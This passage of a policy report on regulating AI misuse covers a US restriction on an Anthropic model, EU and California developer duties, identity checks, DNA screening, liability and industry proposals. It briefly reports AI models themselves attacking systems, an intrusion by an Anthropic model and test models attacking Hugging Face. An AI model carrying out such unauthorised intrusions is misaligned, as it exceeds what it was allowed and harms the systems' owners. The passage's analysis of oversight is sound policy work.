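It is much less clear whether the restriction prevented any misuse. Cody argues that it was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were still available elsewhere. An attacker could switch to another company's model, while defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access for nearly three weeks. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not.

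In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) considers the overall result a licensing system in practice. Conner also points out that the government has not released its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether a company that joins may still share models with other governments. The second question matters for the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before their release.

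Companies have seen the government take a rival's product off the market by letter, so they have reason to treat the voluntary system as compulsory. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An ordinary licensing law would at least state what an applicant has to prove, how long the government may take and where to appeal, whereas developers can now only guess what would prompt another letter.

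Legal objections began before the letter. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the executive order for relying on broad presidential discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, describes the controls on Anthropic as "unprecedented". *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents them as further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system.

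Hale (2026) reports in *'Way out of line'* that the government also faced a lawsuit over the restriction by 24 June. The government lifted the restriction six days later. Courts often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so the case may never settle whether the government can impose such a restriction again.

A permanent licensing law would also face a constitutional question, because the First Amendment strongly protects Americans from having to get government permission before they publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. In a 1979 dispute over whether the government could block publication, a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* from publishing its hydrogen bomb article,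 but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

### Duties on developers in Europe and California

The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

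Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control of the AI. The first three are largely about malicious use. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to companies that do not sign.

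California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers more discretion. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with computing power above the threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

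This definition leaves out much of the misuse described in earlier sections. It would not cover an ordinary bombing planned with a chatbot, because the bomb is not one of the listed weapons. It would not cover a cyberattack closely directed by a person either. The law also excludes information that people can readily find in similar form without AI. The attack plans that GAO's investigators obtained would therefore probably fall outside the definition, regardless of how many people such an attack might kill.

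The two systems also differ on stolen weights. In California, a developer must report theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Under the European code, the theft alone counts as a serious incident, which a signatory must report within five days. The European rule is better suited to preventing misuse because a warning is most useful before the thief has hurt anyone.

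Neither law has a long enough record to show whether it reduces misuse, but there is some evidence about the safety frameworks both rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks and found that independent oversight was largely absent. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

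That study came out just before SB 53 took effect, so companies may have improved since. But the finding shows a weakness in any law that requires a company to follow its own plan, because a vague plan is easy to follow. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which the study warns could gradually weaken standards across the industry.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million. A $1 million fine is unlikely to affect when a company releases a model expected to earn billions, although a public finding that the company broke its own promises might.

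### Identity checks on cloud and model customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Windows Central's *Microsoft outlines its 'AI Customer Commitments' to keep artificial intelligence in check* describes Microsoft's earlier plan to apply the same idea to AI, called KY3C, under which a company should know its cloud, its customers and its content. Microsoft now wants governments to require such checks from sellers of frontier-scale computing and of access to high-risk capabilities.

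American law does not generally require companies to verify who their AI customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. Some AI developers already verify some customers through trusted access programmes, but only for the capabilities they have chosen to restrict.

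Microsoft's proposal would require providers to check customers' identities, find out who ultimately controls the access, and watch for signs that someone has taken over an account. Finding out who controls the access might have exposed the platform that passed scientists' questions about dangerous viruses to Claude. Watching for account takeovers is aimed at extortionists who use stolen keys. Neither would help much against customers who give their real identity but hide their intentions.

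Experience in banking suggests modest expectations for identity checks. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This shows that determined offenders often get past identity checks, although the estimate does not count crimes that people abandoned because moving the money was too difficult.

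Identity checks on everyone also burden people who have good reasons to avoid them. A journalist investigating a government, or a researcher in a country without reliable identity documents, could lose access. The provider would also hold records that a hacker or an abusive government might want. Limiting the checks to the most dangerous capabilities and to very large computing orders, such as 10,000 chips, would avoid most of these problems, since few journalists need to place orders that large.

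### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence has to obtain the DNA, usually from a company that makes it to order. A company that screens orders compares each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Screening acts on a physical step, so it works whether the customer got advice from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

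The US federal government has promoted screening mainly through research funding. A 2024 framework told recipients of federal money to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it with a stricter one. Funding conditions do not bind private buyers who receive no federal money. Britain's guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Microsoft's December paper still called on governments to strengthen screening of both customers and sequences.

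Tests of existing screening show why voluntary measures may not be enough. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 scientists at Microsoft reported that screening software missed many AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. This improvement is encouraging because it shows that companies can strengthen screening quickly once they know what it misses.

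If 95% of DNA sellers screen orders perfectly, an informed buyer who wants to avoid screening will go to the other 5%. A law requiring every seller to screen may therefore achieve more than better software at companies that already do. But a national law does not bind foreign sellers, and laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site.

The forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected covered screening and controls on AI together, so they do not show what screening would achieve alone. Screening has an important advantage over controls on AI because a screening company can update its list at any time, while a developer cannot change other people's copies of a model after publishing its weights.

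### Liability and incident response

If developers have to pay for the harm their models help cause, they have a reason to prevent it even when no rule specifies how. Victims in most countries can already sue for negligence, but they have to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. A deliberate attack makes this harder because the developer can blame the attacker. Even under the strict liability that Aguirre proposes, victims would have to show that the model helped cause the harm.

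The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury or damage caused by a defect without showing that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer remains liable for a defect even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This exclusion could cover a hobbyist's model but probably not one that a company publishes to attract customers.

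Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million because it can't lose more than it is worth. Liability gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover the risk.

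Liability fits fraud better because the losses are smaller, victims can document them, and the companies involved can usually afford to pay. A developer that had to compensate each victim of an app like the AI dating service might look more closely at customers who send 170,000 messages a day. There is no good evidence yet on how much such lawsuits would change developers' behaviour.

Once an attack has begun, governments and companies need to know about it quickly. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find an intrusion by one of its models, and a reporting deadline would not have made the company look for it sooner.

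Microsoft proposes requiring companies to report the most serious incidents and giving them a separate, protected way to share near misses and warning signs. The separation is useful because a company may hesitate to describe a near miss if regulators or opposing lawyers could use the report against it. The terms of the protection matter, however, because it could also help a company hide negligence.

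### Proposals from Microsoft, OpenAI and the Brennan Center

Three proposals from the autumn and winter of 2026 combine these tools differently, partly because they start with different dangers. Microsoft's proposal covers almost every stage. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, lists its five main requests: limits on dangerous capabilities, safety regulation with government testing, checks on cloud customers, better preparation for incidents, and international cooperation.

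The paper proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wants Congress to pass a law by the middle of 2027 letting the government halt or delay releases it judges too dangerous. Such a law would strengthen the legal basis for the power used against Anthropic in June. Because Microsoft sells cloud computing, it would have to carry out customer checks itself, though it could afford them more easily than a small competitor.

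OpenAI puts more weight on defence. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from June, proposed a national framework based on state safety laws, a stronger federal testing centre and a plan to make society more resilient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* describes the national framework as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn rules from California, New York and Illinois into national law.

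The October sequel focuses on computer security. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, model hosting services, businesses that build on models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants public investment in neglected problems such as underfunded software maintenance. These measures would reduce harm from attackers whom no developer can see, but they would place heavy demands on other organisations. OpenAI left its proposals for slowing frontier development to a later paper.

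*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must extend beyond public release to "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". A rule that applies only when a model is released would not address an executive who uses an unreleased model to hack a rival, or a government agency that gets a private version.

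The incidents of summer 2026 made this argument more persuasive. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so rules about public release would not have applied. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of science-based rules for AI experiments. A year earlier, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers would use the most advanced systems internally first, making internal use a major source of both benefits and risks.

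Existing law only partly addresses misuse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of these exemptions, the Act does not cover some of the insiders and rulers whom Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to plot a coup.

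The proposals mostly complement one another, but they could conflict over who should hold a dangerous capability. Microsoft proposes stronger public control as a last resort. If that means only the state may use a model, the model would be harder for outsiders to misuse but easier for officials to misuse. The Brennan Center's concern would then apply to the government as much as to a company. A law giving officials that control would need independent inspectors and courts able to check how they used it.

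### After the weights are public

Several of these tools lose most of their force when a capable model becomes available to download:

| Tool | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Cover more powerful successors, but not existing copies |
| Chip export controls | Limit large-scale use and retraining in some countries |
| Government approval of releases | Nothing for that model |
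| Duties on the developer | Little, because the developer cannot monitor or correct copies |
| Checks on cloud customers | Reach people who rent computers, but not those who own them |
| DNA synthesis screening | Work as before |
| Liability | Reach a publisher that victims can identify and that can pay |
| Incident response | Work as before |

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is a likely one. Holding a model with a trillion one-byte weights in memory would take at least six chips with 192 gigabytes each. Many criminals would rent that equipment or pay a company that hosts the model, and governments could require either business to check its customers. Those checks would not stop a state agency that bought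 its own chips, or someone who ran a smaller model on a laptop.

OpenAI's proposed duties for hosting services matter more for open-weight models than any duty on the original developer. A host can monitor users, ban them and stop offering a dangerous model, even if it did not create the model and cannot recall other copies. Some users would move to private computers, but they would have to find and run the equipment themselves.

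The most useful time to regulate an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. Mills reports that Microsoft's plan would exempt open-weight models, as well as smaller ones. If the exemption covered compulsory testing and the power to halt a release, the government could block a closed model, which its developer could still monitor and withdraw, but not an equally capable open-weight model. Such a model could appear within four to seven months of the closed one, based on the lag the AI Security Institute measured for cyber capabilities.
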